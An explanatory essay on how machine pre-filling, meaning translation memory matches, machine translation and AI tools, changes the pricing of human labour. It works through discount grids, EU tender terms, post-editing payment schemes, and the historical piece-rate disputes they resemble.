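# How Machine Pre-Filling of Work Changes the Pricing and Valuation of Human Labor

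## What it means to price work a machine has partly done

Machine pre-filling means that a machine completes part or all of a work product before a person checks, corrects or finishes it. Translators have worked this way for decades, and lawyers and programmers now do too. The person's remaining work is to read, check, correct and complete the product, and to answer for the result. This work is awkward to price because the usual rates in these trades, per word or per hour, date from a time when a person did the whole job.

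A translator receives a 1,000-word text that a machine has already translated. Translating it from scratch would have taken two hours, and the translator would have charged €100, at €0.10 a word. Working from the machine's draft takes one hour. One could argue for a price of €100, because the client receives an equally good text, or for €50, because the work took half as long.

Actual prices tend to fall between the two. In *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) surveyed freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland. Belgian agencies, which buy translation from freelancers and sell it to clients, paid them on average €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing (correcting machine translation to an agreed standard). At €0.06 a word, the text above would earn the translator €60. Whether that is a good deal depends on how much time the machine saves.

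### What is left for the person to do

In its standard on post-editing, ISO (2017) distinguishes two levels. Light post-editing aims only for a text that readers can understand, while full post-editing aims for a product comparable to a human translation. A buyer of full post-editing is therefore asking for the old product at a new price. ISO also notes that a post-editor works with three texts (the source, the machine's output and the final version), while a translator works with two.

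Much of this work leaves no trace in the result. Checking a correct sentence against the original takes time that buyers can easily miss. The Translation Centre for the Bodies of the European Union's tender for post-editing requires contractors to verify every segment, whatever its status, according to Slator's *Post-Editing Machine Translation according to the European Union*. When Girletti and Lefer (2024), in *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training*, had 20 master's students correct short machine translations, the editing software did not time sentences the students left unchanged. The recorded times were therefore too low, and a price based on them would have paid nothing for checking those sentences.

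### Three bases for payment

A piece rate pays per unit of output, such as a word or a page. A time rate pays per hour worked. A fixed fee is one agreed sum for one agreed job.

Translators mostly charge by the word, although 64% of language companies charge by the hour for some work, according to Slator's *How Much Does Translation Cost*. Consultants have traditionally charged by the hour or set a fixed fee for a defined scope, and law firms have long billed by the hour. Workers are often not paid on the basis they prefer. In the Belgian part of the survey by Girletti and Lefer, 59 of 81 freelancers thought an hourly rate was the most suitable for post-editing because it accounts for bad machine output, but agencies paid by the source word in 63 of the 79 post-editing arrangements that respondents described.

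### The arithmetic

Suppose that pre-filling cuts the time per unit by a share t, and that the buyer cuts the price per unit by a share d. Someone who used to earn a price P for a job of T hours now earns P(1 − d) for T(1 − t) hours. Hourly earnings change by this factor:

**(1 − d) / (1 − t)**

If d equals t, the factor is one and hourly earnings don't change, so this is the neutral discount. A smaller discount raises the worker's hourly earnings, and a larger one lowers them.

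The same two numbers show how the buyer and the worker divide the gain. At the old hourly rate, the time saved is worth tP. The buyer gets dP of this through the lower price, and the worker keeps the rest, which is (t − d) / t of the gain.

In the example, t is 50%. Let the agency cut the word rate by 30%, to €0.07. The job now pays €70 for one hour, where it used to pay €100 for two, and hourly earnings rise from €50 to €70. The buyer gains €30. The translator has lost €30 in cash and gained a free hour worth €50 at the old rate, so comes out €20 ahead and keeps 40% of the value of the time saved. Other prices for the same one-hour job divide it differently:

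| Terms | Pay for the job | Discount (d) | Translator's share of the time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word rate or fixed fee unchanged | €100 | 0% | 100% |
| Word rate cut to €0.07 | €70 | 30% | 40% |
| Word rate cut to €0.05, or hourly rate unchanged | €50 | 50% | 0% |
| Word rate cut to €0.04 | €40 | 60% | −20% |

The translator gains the €20 only if the freed hour is worth something. A translator who did 20 such texts a week worked 40 hours for €2,000. The same 20 texts now take 20 hours and pay €1,400, so hourly earnings are up 40% but weekly income is down 30%. To get back to €2,000, the translator needs about 29 texts a week, and to fill 40 hours needs 40 texts, twice as many as before. Some people will be glad of the shorter week, but many freelancers cannot count on finding the extra work. When Girletti and Lefer's respondents explained why they were unhappy with their income, 21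 answers named a falling workload, mostly because of AI.

People often confuse time saved with extra output. The agency Translated (2023), in its *Fair Rate Policy*, promises to split the gains from machine translation equally with its translators. In its example, a translator goes from 600 words an hour to 900 and from €24 an hour to €30. Output per hour rises by 50%, but time per word falls by only a third, so t is 33%. Pay per word drops from 4 cents to about 3.3 cents, so d is 17%, and the translator keeps the promised half of the gains. A buyer who read "50% more output" as "50% less time" and halved the word rate would have cut this translator's earnings to €18 an hour.

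The formula can also be used to estimate time from earnings. Slator quotes two translators from an online forum who describe nearly the same discount. Lieven Malaise charges 30 to 40% less for post-editing and still earns a target rate of €35 an hour, which implies a time saving of about 30 to 40%. Thomas Johansson reports that on EU texts, with a 30% discount, hourly income was often about 40% of what it should have been. If Johansson was comparing this with ordinary translation, correcting the machine's output took about 75% longer than translating from scratch would have. These are forum remarks, and nobody timed either translator, but they show that a discount alone is a poor guide to time saved or hourly pay.

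### Neutral and fair

The neutral discount is much older than computers. In 1861 the carpet firm John Bright & Co. brought in machinery that turned out 240 yards in the time that 160 had taken, and proposed to lower the weavers' rate from 1½d. to 1d. a yard. The time saved per yard (t) and the proposed discount (d) were both one third, so the weavers' earnings would have stayed the same. There was still a dispute, and the firm prosecuted union agents for intimidation before the magistrates. In *Capital Volume One*, Marx reprints a newspaper report of the case. The newspaper took the firm's side, on the grounds that the workmen had no claim to profits from their employer's investment in machines.

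Marx thought that such cuts led to constant battles, partly because a faster machine may also make the work more intense. That reason applies directly to post-editing. The formula counts all hours as equal, so if an hour of correcting is more tiring than an hour of translating, a discount that is neutral by the formula leaves the worker worse off. The formula also leaves out the cost of the machine, which whoever runs it has to recover.

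Employers and workers have also written the division of gains into the pay rule. *When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman, 1995) describes a list agreed in 1872 in the cotton-spinning district of Oldham. The list set the piece rate by dividing a standard weekly wage by the normal output of each type of spinning machine. A machine with a higher normal output therefore carried a lower rate per pound of yarn, which made the neutral discount automatic. Later versions added a clause that shared the gains from faster running between firms and workers.

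American engineers started from the time rate. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911) describes the Towne-Halsey plan, under which a workman who beat the standard time for a job received his usual hourly wage for the hours worked, plus a premium of a quarter to a half of the wages saved. That fraction is (t − d)/t. At one third, the translator in the example would receive €50 for the hour worked and €16.67 for the hour saved, a total of €66.67, which is close to the €70 that a 30% discount yields.

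### How the payment basis sets the discount

Under a piece rate, somebody has to choose d. Under an hourly rate or a fixed fee, d is set by default if the price stays the same. If the hourly rate stays at €50, the one-hour job costs €50, so d equals t and the buyer receives the whole saving. The worker earns the same per hour but gains nothing from the machine and has to find other work for the freed hour. If a fixed fee stays at €100, d is zero and the seller keeps the whole saving, at least until the buyer renegotiates.

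Hourly pay also varies with the time each person takes, which a word rate cannot do. In Girletti and Lefer's classroom exercise, a rate of €0.08 a word paid every student €15.68 for correcting a 196-word text. At €30 an hour, they would have earned €8.63 on average, with the fastest earning €2 and the slowest €32.50. The two methods pay the same only if the work takes about 31 minutes, and the average recorded time was 17. These were students, and two of the slowest may have left the software open, so the spread among professionals could be narrower. But people save very different amounts of time, so a single discount that is neutral on average will overpay some and underpay others.

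A price per day can work like a price per page. The EU Translation Centre asked bidders for a price per eight-hour day, but it also said that it generally expected up to 10 pages a day of translation, 15 of full post-editing or 20 of light post-editing. If one day price covers all three, a page of full post-editing costs a third less than a page of translation, and a page of light post-editing costs half as much. A contractor who can work at those speeds earns the same hourly rate for all three. A contractor who manages only 12 pages of full post-editing in eight hours needs ten hours for the expected 15, so a day price of €400 pays €40 an hour instead of €50. Gerard de Noord, another translator whom Slator quotes, said that anyone with an hourly rate and an hourly quota is "being paid per unit."

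The translation platform Unbabel gets a similar result without a stated quota. It pays its editors by the hour, but an algorithm resets each editor's rate daily according to speed and quality.

### Who runs the machine

The example has so far assumed that both parties know t. Often only one does, and which one depends largely on who runs the machine.

In buyer-side pre-filling, the buyer supplies the machine's output. The EU Translation Centre, for example, sends contractors a file that already contains machine translations and matches from earlier texts. The buyer can therefore measure what the machine contributed before naming a price. Translation agencies have long done this with discount grids, which set a lower word rate the more closely a sentence resembles one already translated. Some buyers also measure the time saved, which is harder. Translated gives its freelancers a free editing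 tool and has monitored the time they spend on machine suggestions since 2011. It can therefore estimate t across its whole pool of translators, while each freelancer knows only their own speed.

In seller-side pre-filling, the seller runs the machine, and the buyer may see only the finished product. *Pricing Consulting Services in the Age of Agentic AI* (Brynjolfsson and Petropoulos, 2026) describes the AI tools that consulting firms use internally as "largely invisible to the client." The slides and reports look the same as before, although one consultant may have produced in hours what once took a team weeks. The paper's argument is mainly theoretical, but it identifies a real weakness of hourly billing. The client can no longer judge from the hours billed how much work went into the product.

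Law firms' clients are in much the same position. ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap* reports a 2025 survey of in-house lawyers in which 59% did not know whether their outside law firms were using generative AI on their matters. Another 37% said some or all of their firms did, and 59% of that group had seen no clear savings. At an unchanged hourly rate, any time saved should show up as a smaller bill. Perhaps the tools had saved little time so far, or the firms had raised their rates or put the freed hours into more work on the same matter. A client who sees only the bill has trouble distinguishing these possibilities, which helps explain why clients now ask for more information. Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026) cites a KPMG survey of 468 general counsel and other senior legal managers in which 82% expected their firms to track and share their use of AI.

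An agency can be both buyer and seller, paying a freelancer to correct a machine's draft and then delivering the corrected text to a client who may not know there was a draft. Freelancers have also used machines on work they sold. Jost Zetzsche, who writes about translation technology, recalled in a 2016 column for the American Translators Association that translators in the 1990s kept quiet about their first tools for reusing old translations and made much more profit on some projects. This lasted until every translation tool included a function that counts how much of a new text matches earlier work, and translators and their clients began to negotiate over the savings.

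## Translation memory discount grids

Those negotiations produced the discount grid. It relies on a translation memory, a database of earlier sentences and their translations.

### From sentence to price

The software splits the text into segments, which are mostly sentences but can also be headings or table cells. It compares each segment with the original sentences in the memory and gives it a match score, a percentage for how closely it resembles the nearest one. The scores fall into bands, and the grid gives each band a weight, which is the share of the full word rate that the buyer pays. Multiplying the number of words in each band by its weight and adding the results gives the weighted word count, which the buyer pays for at the full word rate.

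memoQ's *Match rates from translation memories and LiveDocs corpora*, a page from the manual of a translation program, explains what the bands mean in practice. An exact match (100%) has the same wording as a segment in the memory. At 95 to 99% the words are still the same, but a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a formatting code differs. Below that the words differ too. In a segment of at least eight to ten words, a score of 85 to 94% usually means that one word has changed, 75 to 84% two words, and 50 to 74% more than two. Translators call all these partial matches fuzzy matches.

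Some exact matches, called context matches, score above 100% because the surrounding text is also unchanged, which makes the old translation more likely to fit. In memoQ, a match scores 101% if the segments before and after it are unchanged. On Smartcat, an online translation platform, a match scores 101% if one neighbouring segment is unchanged and 102% if both are, according to the company's *Calculate translation costs*.

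A repetition is a segment that occurs more than once in the new text. Even if the segment has never been translated before, the translator can reuse the first version for later occurrences, which buyers commonly treat as exact matches.

Take a 10,000-word job at €0.10 a word, under an illustrative grid:

| Match with the memory | Words | Weight | Weighted words | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | €400 |
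| 75–84% | 1,500 | 70% | 1,050 | €105 |
| 85–94% | 1,500 | 50% | 750 | €75 |
| 95–99% | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | €30 |
| Exact match | 2,000 | 10% | 200 | €20 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 6,300 | €630 |

The translator receives €630 instead of €1,000, a 37% discount that leaves hourly earnings unchanged if the memory cuts working time by 37%. Each weight also implies a working speed. At the earlier assumption of 500 words and €50 an hour, the €20 for exact matches pays for 24 minutes, in which the translator has to check 2,000 words against the original.

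### Same text, different count

There is no standard method of scoring matches, so two programs can place the same sentence in different discount bands. Guyon (2012), writing for the Canadian government's Translation Bureau, tried two programs on "Our country is beautiful" and three variants that replaced "beautiful" with "big", "strong" or "important". One program scored the match at 75% and the other at 80%, because the second does not weight all words equally.

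Both scores fall in the same band of the grid above, so the price would not change here. But 75% is the bottom of that band, and a slightly stricter program would score these sentences as new text. If that happened to all 1,500 words in the band, the price of the job would rise from €630 to €675 for the same text and memory.

A Spanish translation company ran into a larger difference in 2015. Parra Escartín and Arcedillo, in *Machine translation evaluation made fuzzier*, wanted a text with plenty of words in every band for an experiment with ten of the company's translators. They chose a software guide based on a Trados Studio count, then loaded it into memoQ. Trados counted 1,044 words in the 95–99% band, and memoQ counted 231. The number of words without a useful match rose from 3,388 in Trados to 3,804 in memoQ. With the weights in the table above, the totals are 4,625 weighted words in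 Trados and 5,014 in memoQ. At €0.10 a word, the job would pay €462 by the Trados count and €501 by the memoQ count, or 8.4% more.

The program's settings also affect the price. In memoQ, a user can attach a penalty to a memory, or to a particular translator's work, that seems unreliable, and this lowers the score of every match from that source. A penalty of one point turns an exact match into a 99% match, which triples its weight in the grid above. The program can also automatically correct numbers and formatting codes in an old translation and raise the match's score. A translator who agrees to a grid has therefore not yet agreed to a price, because the price also depends on the program, its settings and the memory, all of which the buyer often chooses.

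### How the discount became customary

Translation memory discounts were common by 2008, but McKay (2008), in *Translation memory discounts*, a post on a website for freelance translators, called the subject contentious. According to the post, some translators gave no discount, some discounted only exact matches and repetitions, and others used a graduated scale that went down to 75% matches or even 50%.

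Many legal and financial translators whom McKay knew rarely had to give discounts, while many technical translators would have gone out of business if they had refused to give them. The difference makes sense, since much of a product manual is repeated in the next edition. A translation studio said in 2010 that it usually charged half its rate for exact matches and repetitions and the full rate for everything else. The 10,000-word job would have cost €900 on those terms.

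Parra Escartín and Arcedillo reported in 2015 that buyers generally discounted matches above 75% and paid the full rate below that, on the assumption that weaker matches save no time. They also noted a lack of research behind the rule. The manual's description of the bands suggests a rough justification. Below 75%, more than two words in an ordinary sentence have changed, and at some point it is quicker to translate from scratch. But that point need not be 75%, and translators disagree about where it is. One commenter on McKay's post thought that no sane translator would discount anything below 75%, at least in Trados, while others set the limit higher.

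Not every buyer follows the custom. In *CAT tools grid and pricing*, Dema (2020) asked other translators on a forum about a grid that an agency had sent. Dema had worked mainly as an interpreter and had never seen one before. The agency offered half the word rate for matches from 50% to 94%, and 15% of it for matches from 95% to 99%. The grid had no line for exact matches, and several translators took this to mean that the agency would pay nothing for them. Sheila Wilson said she would never accept a discount on matches from 50% to 74%. Another translator called fuzzy matches below 85% almost worthless. Samuel Murray advised refusing discounts on matches below 75%, or below 85% if Dema felt bold enough. Dema needed the experience and was willing to try the agency's terms. This is only one thread, but it shows that the custom does little to protect newcomers who don't know about it.

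### Grids in EU contracts

The EU institutions buy translation through public tenders, so some of their grids are public. The institutions measure text in standard pages of 1,500 characters without spaces, or roughly 250 words, and apply the weights to pages instead of words.

Under the European Parliament's *SPA+ Page Count* (2024), an exact match counts for 10% of its length, a 95–99% match for 15% and an 82–94% match for 50%. Everything below 82% counts in full. Amendments have lower weights of 5%, 10% and 30%, perhaps because they repeat so much of the text they would change. The Parliament's system searches up to five databases for each segment. If it finds no match, it strips any bullet or paragraph number from the start of the segment and tries again.

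The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Draft Framework Contract*, written for a 2025 tender for legal translation into Irish, applies the discount from a much lower match level, 65%. But it weights exact matches at 20%, twice the Parliament's usual weight. The stated reason for paying for them at all is that the contractor still has to check these segments and make them consistent with the rest of the text.

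In 2017 the European Commission's *Tender specifications* set the rate at 20% of the page price for exact matches, 50% for matches of 85 to 99%, and the full price for everything else. The Commission also paid 50% of the page price for revision, in which a contractor compares a finished translation with the original and corrects it. Contractors also had to revise their own translations in full, including the exact matches. So a page that needed checking but no corrections earned 50% as a revision job, but only 20% as a page of exact matches. A sentence from the memory has usually been checked before, which justifies some difference, but perhaps not one this large.

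The table below applies each grid to the 10,000-word job, assuming that the fuzzy matches score 80%, 90% and 97%, the new text has no match at all, and Dema's agency pays nothing for exact matches.

| Grid | Exact match | Fuzzy matches | Full rate | Weighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2017 | 20% | 85–99%: 50% | below 85% | 7,150 |
| European Parliament, most documents | 10% | 95–99%: 15%; 82–94%: 50% | below 82% | 6,600 |
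| Illustrative grid | 10% | 95–99%: 30%; 85–94%: 50%; 75–84%: 70% | below 75% | 6,300 |
| European Parliament, amendments | 5% | 95–99%: 10%; 82–94%: 30% | below 82% | 6,150 |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | 20% | 82–99%: 30%; 65–81%: 50% | below 65% | 5,900 |
| Smartcat's standard grid | 0% | 95–99%: 10%; 85–94%: 40%; 75–84%: 70% | below 75% | 5,750 |
| Agency grid posted by Dema | 0% | 95–99%: 15%; 50–94%: 50% | below 50% | 5,650 |

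At €0.10 a word, the same job pays between €565 and €715, depending on the grid. The Court's grid pays near the bottom of that range, despite its relatively high weight for exact matches, because it halves the pay for the 1,500 words that score 80%.

Steep match discounts need not mean low pay. Bidders for the EU contracts knew the weights when they set their page price, so they could ask for more to compensate. Daniel Williams similarly advised Dema to set a word rate high enough to cover the discounts. This works less well over time, because the Court's draft rules out any revision of the price, the contract can run for four years, and the memory will probably grow in that time. If the weights are too low for the work that matches require, the contractor's hourly earnings will fall as matches make up more of the text.

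The reductions can be large. The European Parliament's *Instructions for Main Contractors* (2026) include a sample report on a 174-page document, mostly in English. After the deductions, a contractor translating it into Croatian would be paid for just under 66 pages, or 38% of the total. The Parliament counts pages separately for each target language because the memory may hold a sentence in one language but not in another. The contractor must still check the exact matches, and the Parliament's *Quality Handbook for External Contractors* (2024) makes the contractor responsible for their quality.

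In all these contracts the buyer does the counting, but the contractor may be able to check the result. The European Commission's *Your Guide to Working with DGT* (2025), for current contractors, shows that the Commission still reduces page counts for matches and repetitions. Its job offers can include a file with the page count and a package with the translation memories it is based on. The Parliament supplies a segment-by-segment breakdown on request. Freelancers on online platforms may be less able to check. Murray warned Dema that most online tools give translators no way to check the calculation.

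### Translators who share a memory

An agency with an urgent text often divides it among several translators who work at the same time and share one memory. Each segment that one translator finishes can then become a match for the others. Smartcat recalculates the weights as the work goes on.

Suppose Josh and Andy each have a 20-word sentence to translate, and the two sentences are 90% alike. The memory contains neither, so the estimate treats both as new text. Josh finishes first and earns €2.00 at €0.10 a word. His sentence goes into the shared memory, so Andy's becomes a 90% match, and Andy earns €0.80 under Smartcat's standard grid. If Andy had finished first, Josh would have earned the lower amount.

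Andy has Josh's translation to work from, so the discount follows the usual logic. But he accepted the job before the match existed, and his pay now depends on how fast a colleague works. The client's final bill is lower than the estimate for the same reason.

Smartcat also credits a segment only to the first person or system to confirm it. If the software fills in a match and confirms it before a translator joins the job, the translator earns nothing for that segment, even after correcting it. The same happens if a project manager confirms it by mistake. Smartcat advises managers to check the revision history in such cases and pay the translator manually.

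### The dispute over fairness

Buyers argue that they have already paid for the sentence once. In McKay's example, an instruction changes from "press the green button" to "press the red button", and a client can reasonably say that only one of the four words needs translating. McKay thought it close to ridiculous to give no discount on a manual that a company regularly updates.

Translators reply that they have to read the sentence, find the difference and change it, which can take as long as typing a new translation. Kevin Lossner commented on McKay's post that fuzzy matches in German often took longer than new text. Changing one noun in a German sentence can also require changing the article and adjective before it.

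Guyon objected to the score itself. In "Our country is beautiful", the first three words are easy to translate and the adjective is hard. If only the adjective changes, three quarters of the words still match, but far more than a quarter of the work remains. Grids also don't account for segment length. Guyon compared "Government of Canada" repeated ten times, which is 30 words, with a 31-word sentence about usernames and passwords that occurs once. If all of these are exact matches, a grid deducts nearly the same amount for both, even though reusing the long sentence saves the translator real work and the ten short matches save almost none.

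Translating a short segment can require reading more text than the segment contains. Guyon found at least three French translations of "corporate software" on Canadian government websites. To choose between them, a translator may have to read surrounding text more than ten times as long as the phrase.

Context matches can fail too. The French sentence "Je l'adore" means "I love her" after a sentence about Jane and "I love him" after one about Jacques. A program that compares neighbouring sentences will detect the changed name, but it will miss a change in the person's sex if the text states it only once, 25 pages earlier.

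The two sides partly disagree about whether the buyer is paying for sentences or for work. If the buyer is paying for sentences, an exact match should be free, as in Smartcat's standard grid; if for work, the buyer should pay for the time needed to check the match, which is close to the Court's reasoning. McKay remembered a translator's rate sheet that combined the two by making exact matches free only if the client did not want the translator to read them. Timing translators can show how long checking takes, but not whether the price should cover sentences or work.

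### Who owns the memory

The argument that the buyer has already paid for a sentence is strongest when the buyer owns the translation. The Commission's page price in 2017 included the transfer of rights to the EU and, when the Commission asked for them, the creation and delivery of translation memories. A contractor's own sentences could therefore reduce the number of paid pages in later jobs, including jobs that went to other contractors.

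The same tender made one exception. If the Commission sent a contractor a new version of a document the contractor had already translated, every modified segment counted as new text, whatever its match score, unless the only change was a deletion. A sentence with one changed word might score 90% and would normally earn half the price, but under the exception it earned the full price. This was generous, because the contractor already knew the text and probably needed less time than anyone else.

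Murray told Dema that if the client does not supply the old translations, the grid is irrelevant and the translator should receive the full rate. At the full rate, a freelancer who has built up a private memory benefits from any time it saves, as translators did in the 1990s.

An agency working between a client and a translator can use two grids for the same job. Smartcat lets agencies set one for the client and another for the translator, and the two don't have to match. An agency that billed the 10,000-word job by the illustrative grid and paid its translator by Smartcat's standard grid would charge for 6,300 words and pay for 5,750. A contract clause published by Law Insider, an online library of contract texts, entitles the agency to apply the client's discount to the translator's pay as well.

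## Ways of paying for corrected machine translation

Match scores cannot be used to price machine translation. A match score measures how similar a new sentence is to an old one whose translation a person has already approved. If the two originals are 90% alike, most of the old translation should still be right, and the software can show the translator which words of the original have changed. No one has approved any part of a machine translation, so even if it reads well, someone has to compare the whole sentence with the original to know whether it is right.

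Buyers therefore need another basis for the discount. They can guess, time translators on a sample, count the changes afterwards or use software to predict how good the draft is. *How do LSPs compute MT discounts?* (Scansani and Mhedhbi, 2020) starts from guidelines by the industry organisation TAUS. According to these guidelines, a good scheme sets the price in advance, is fair to everyone involved and suits the language pair and type of text. This is difficult because, when the price is set in advance, someone bears the risk of a bad draft.

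### Flat discounts

The most common scheme is a flat discount on the per-word translation rate. *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model* (Sakamoto and Bawa Mason, 2024) puts the typical discount at 25 to 40%. According to Girletti and Lefer, the French translators' association SFT reports that full post-editing usually costs 70 to 80% of the translation rate, and light post-editing as little as 30%.

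With a per-word rate, both sides know the price before the work starts, and the translator bears the risk of a bad draft. At €0.06 a word, a 1,000-word text pays €60. If the draft is so poor that correcting it takes 90 minutes instead of an hour, the translator earns €40 an hour instead of €60.

Some buyers treat all machine output as a match with a fixed score, as Zetzsche noted in his 2016 column. An agency might count every machine-translated segment as a 75–84% match, which earns 70% of the word rate in the illustrative grid. The agency can then price memory matches and machine output with one grid, but the discount on machine output is a flat 30%, regardless of the quality of each sentence.

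Sakamoto and Bawa Mason discussed these choices with representatives of eight agencies in a 90-minute online focus group in September 2022. The Association of Translation Companies, a British trade association for which Bawa Mason works part-time, chose the participants. Most of the agencies were small or medium-sized, and they were based in the UK, other parts of Europe, and the Middle East. The six that had answered a questionnaire beforehand all used word rates. Three of them also used hourly rates, and three used edit distance.

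The participants liked word rates because clients can see the cost in advance, but they found it hard to choose a fair discount. One pointed out that the sentences in a translation memory are usually consistent with each other, while a machine's sentences may not be. The translator then has to make them consistent, and the discount used for memory matches does not account for this extra work.

### Discounts based on a timed test

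An agency can reduce the guesswork in setting a price by timing the post-editor. Girletti and Lefer describe a simple method from the blog of the language company RWS. The post-editor works for an hour, then divides their usual hourly rate by the number of words corrected. Someone who charges €50 an hour and corrects 800 words would charge 6.25 cents a word for the rest of the project. This price suits both the text and the post-editor if the first hour is typical. Scansani and Mhedhbi considered the method inefficient because the agency would have to repeat the test whenever the translator, subject or language changed.

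The translation agency Acolad reportedly tests each machine translation engine by having one linguist grade every sentence in a 3,000-word sample from 1 (no editing needed) to 4 (needs a new translation). Acolad treats the grades like translation memory match scores and computes a result similar to a weighted word count. It adds a penalty for the worst sentences, because reading and deleting a useless draft before translating takes longer than translating from scratch.

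Another linguist corrects 5,000 words and reports the time taken. Acolad compares this person's speed with an assumed 357 words an hour for ordinary translation, or 2,500 words in a seven-hour day:

**coefficient = 1 / (1 + increase in speed)**

At 500 words an hour, the speed has increased by 40% and the coefficient is 71%, the share of the original time that the work still takes. Paying 71% of the word rate would therefore keep the translator's hourly earnings the same. Scansani and Mhedhbi write that Acolad subtracts the coefficient from the word rate, but also that a higher coefficient means a smaller discount, which only makes sense if the coefficient is the share of the rate that the translator receives. The company averages the results from the two linguists and rounds up, which slightly favours the translator.

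The final coefficients for four engines were 63%, 63%, 73% and 81%, so the discounts ranged from 19% to 37%. Even two engines for medical texts differed, with coefficients of 81% for English into German and 63% for German into Italian. A single discount for all machine output would not have reflected these differences.

The weak point is the assumed speed of 357 words an hour. With an English–German engine for fashion texts, the linguist corrected about 605 words an hour, which pays €38 an hour at 63% of €0.10 a word. That is slightly more than before for a translator who normally manages 357 words an hour, but €12 an hour less for one who normally manages 500. Each timing also comes from one person, although Acolad repeats the test if the results look contradictory or extreme.

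Another approach is to find out what terms translators would accept. Scansani and Mhedhbi summarise a 2013 experiment in which translators could choose between translating and post-editing, and the organisers improved the terms for post-editing until at least 75% chose it. In some language pairs, post-editing had to pay more than translation to reach that share. Translators may have expected post-editing to be slow or unpleasant, and a timed test would not measure the unpleasantness.

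### Hourly pay

Hourly pay moves the risk of a bad draft to the buyer. At €50 an hour, a poor draft that takes 90 minutes to correct costs the buyer €75 instead of €50, and the translator's hourly earnings stay the same. The buyer also pays more if the translator is slow, and doesn't know the final price until the work is done.

The agencies in the focus group found hourly rates the least useful method because translation is often a small part of a client's larger project, and the client wants a figure for the budget. One participant said that hourly pricing was "too up-in-the-air" for clients.

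Hourly pay also requires someone to record the hours. Of the three agencies that used hourly rates, two relied on the translator's own report and one on software. GALA, an association of language companies, asks whether editing time should include pauses and research, and how far an employer can track it without intruding. On short jobs, rounding can affect pay as much as the hourly rate does. In Girletti and Lefer's classroom exercise, a student paid €30 an hour in 15-minute blocks would have received €7.50 for 15 minutes of work and €15 for 16 minutes.

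### Payment by edit distance

Edit distance measures how much the translator changed. Software compares the machine's draft with the finished text and finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other. Slator describes the calculation, which in words is:

**edit distance = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / number of words in the longer text**

Some versions count characters instead of words, and some count moving a phrase as a single change.

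Suppose a machine translation leaves out the word "not" from "Patients who take this medicine should not drive or operate machinery until at least twelve hours after the last dose." The translator inserts one word, and the longer text has 20 words, so the edit distance is 1/20, or 5%. By this measure the draft is nearly perfect, but its instruction to patients is dangerous. To find the missing word, the translator has to compare the whole sentence with the original.

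Phrase's *Net Rate Schemes (TMS)*, a page from the manual of a translation platform, explains how edits set the price. After the translator finishes, the program compares each machine-translated segment with the corrected version, scores it like a memory match and applies a discount grid. If the sentence about driving scores 95%, the translator earns 30% of the full rate under the illustrative grid, or €0.60 instead of €2. If the machine had included "not", the translator would have earned €0.20 for the same reading. At €50 an hour, €0.60 pays for 43 seconds of work and €0.20 for 14.

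The price is uncertain until delivery, and sometimes even after that. One agency in the focus group had no tool to measure edit distance, so it could not pay its freelancers until its client had calculated it. Girletti and Lefer mention companies that agree on a minimum and maximum charge in advance and settle the exact amount afterwards.

In principle, the buyer bears the risk of a bad draft, because more errors lead to a higher price. But this protects the translator only if drafts that take longer also need more changes. Acolad's four tests suggest that they may not. The speeds below follow from the company's coefficients:

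| Engine | Share of the draft changed | Words corrected per hour |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, fashion | 41% | 605 |
| German–Italian, medical | 41% | 576 |
| German–Italian, legal | 34% | 496 |
| English–German, medical | 30% | 441 |

The slowest job had the fewest changes, so payment by edit distance would have paid the least for it. Four tests on different texts cannot establish a general rule, but the result is plausible because a translator can spend ten minutes researching a medical term and then leave it unchanged.

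Paying by bands of edit distance adds a further problem, because a small difference in editing can double the pay. Girletti and Lefer's students earned €0.04 a word if they had changed 1 to 25% of the text, and €0.08 if they had changed 26 to 74%. On the 196-word text, eighteen students earned €7.84, while the two who had changed more than 25% earned €15.68. Before calculating their own pay, 7 of 20 students considered edit distance the fairest method. Afterwards, none of the 15 who answered wanted to use it; ten chose word rates and five chose hourly rates.

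The agencies had doubts too. Four of the eight used edit distance, but three of these used it only with some clients and not with their own translators, which put two of them at risk of a loss. One participant complained that the tools don't count the time a linguist spends thinking about a sentence, and said that good translators refuse the work. Another worried that the method encourages needless changes.

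Edit distance also requires a fixed draft to compare with the final text. By 2016 some translation programs took fragments from several engines, and one changed its suggestion after each word the translator typed. Zetzsche concluded that translators could no longer measure the machine's contribution consistently and should charge by the project or by time, as electricians and lawyers do.

### Rates based on average time to edit

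The company Translated bases its rates on its translators' average time to edit, which is the time a translator spends on a segment divided by the number of words in it. When the average falls, the company lowers the word rate under its promise to split the gains. In its example, time to edit falls from six seconds a word to four, and the word rate falls from 4 cents to 3.3.

Translators know this rate before they start, and it covers thinking as well as typing. But it is based on an average, so each translator bears the risk that a text is worse than average. If a text still takes six seconds a word, the lower rate pays €20 an hour instead of €24.

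Translated's average time to edit may also leave out time spent checking segments that translators left unchanged. The company measures time to edit in Matecat, its free editing tool, which did not time unchanged segments in Girletti and Lefer's class. If Translated's averages have the same gap, it would grow as the machine improves, because more segments would need no changes.

### Rates based on automatic quality estimates

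Quality estimation software predicts how good a machine translation is before anyone corrects it. In 2020 Scansani and Mhedhbi knew of one translation program, Memsource, with this feature. It gave machine-translated sentences a match rate, as if they came from a translation memory, so an agency could price them with an ordinary discount grid. Memsource is now part of Phrase, whose current system gives each segment a score from 0 to 100, predicting how a human reviewer would grade the translation under a standard system for classifying errors. Phrase calls scores of 95 and above excellent and scores below 75 poor.

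Such a score would let a buyer price each sentence separately before the work starts. One focus group participant wanted something similar, an edit distance that the agency could calculate at the beginning of a project. But the software predicts quality, not working time, and it can be wrong. If it gives the sentence about driving a score of 98, the translator will earn very little under the grid for finding the error. Sakamoto and Bawa Mason also doubted that a tool could predict effort fairly, because effort depends on the translator's experience and skill as well as on the text.

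Buyers can also use the scores to decide which segments a person sees. Phrase lets managers set a threshold and send only the segments below it to human review. MultiLingual's *ModelFront Announces Outcome-Based Pricing* describes a payment scheme based on this idea. ModelFront's software checks each translation, whether it comes from a large language model or a conventional translation engine, and sometimes corrects it. The client pays ModelFront for every word in the segments the software approves, and nobody reads those segments. ModelFront charges nothing for the rest, which the client sends to human post-editors.

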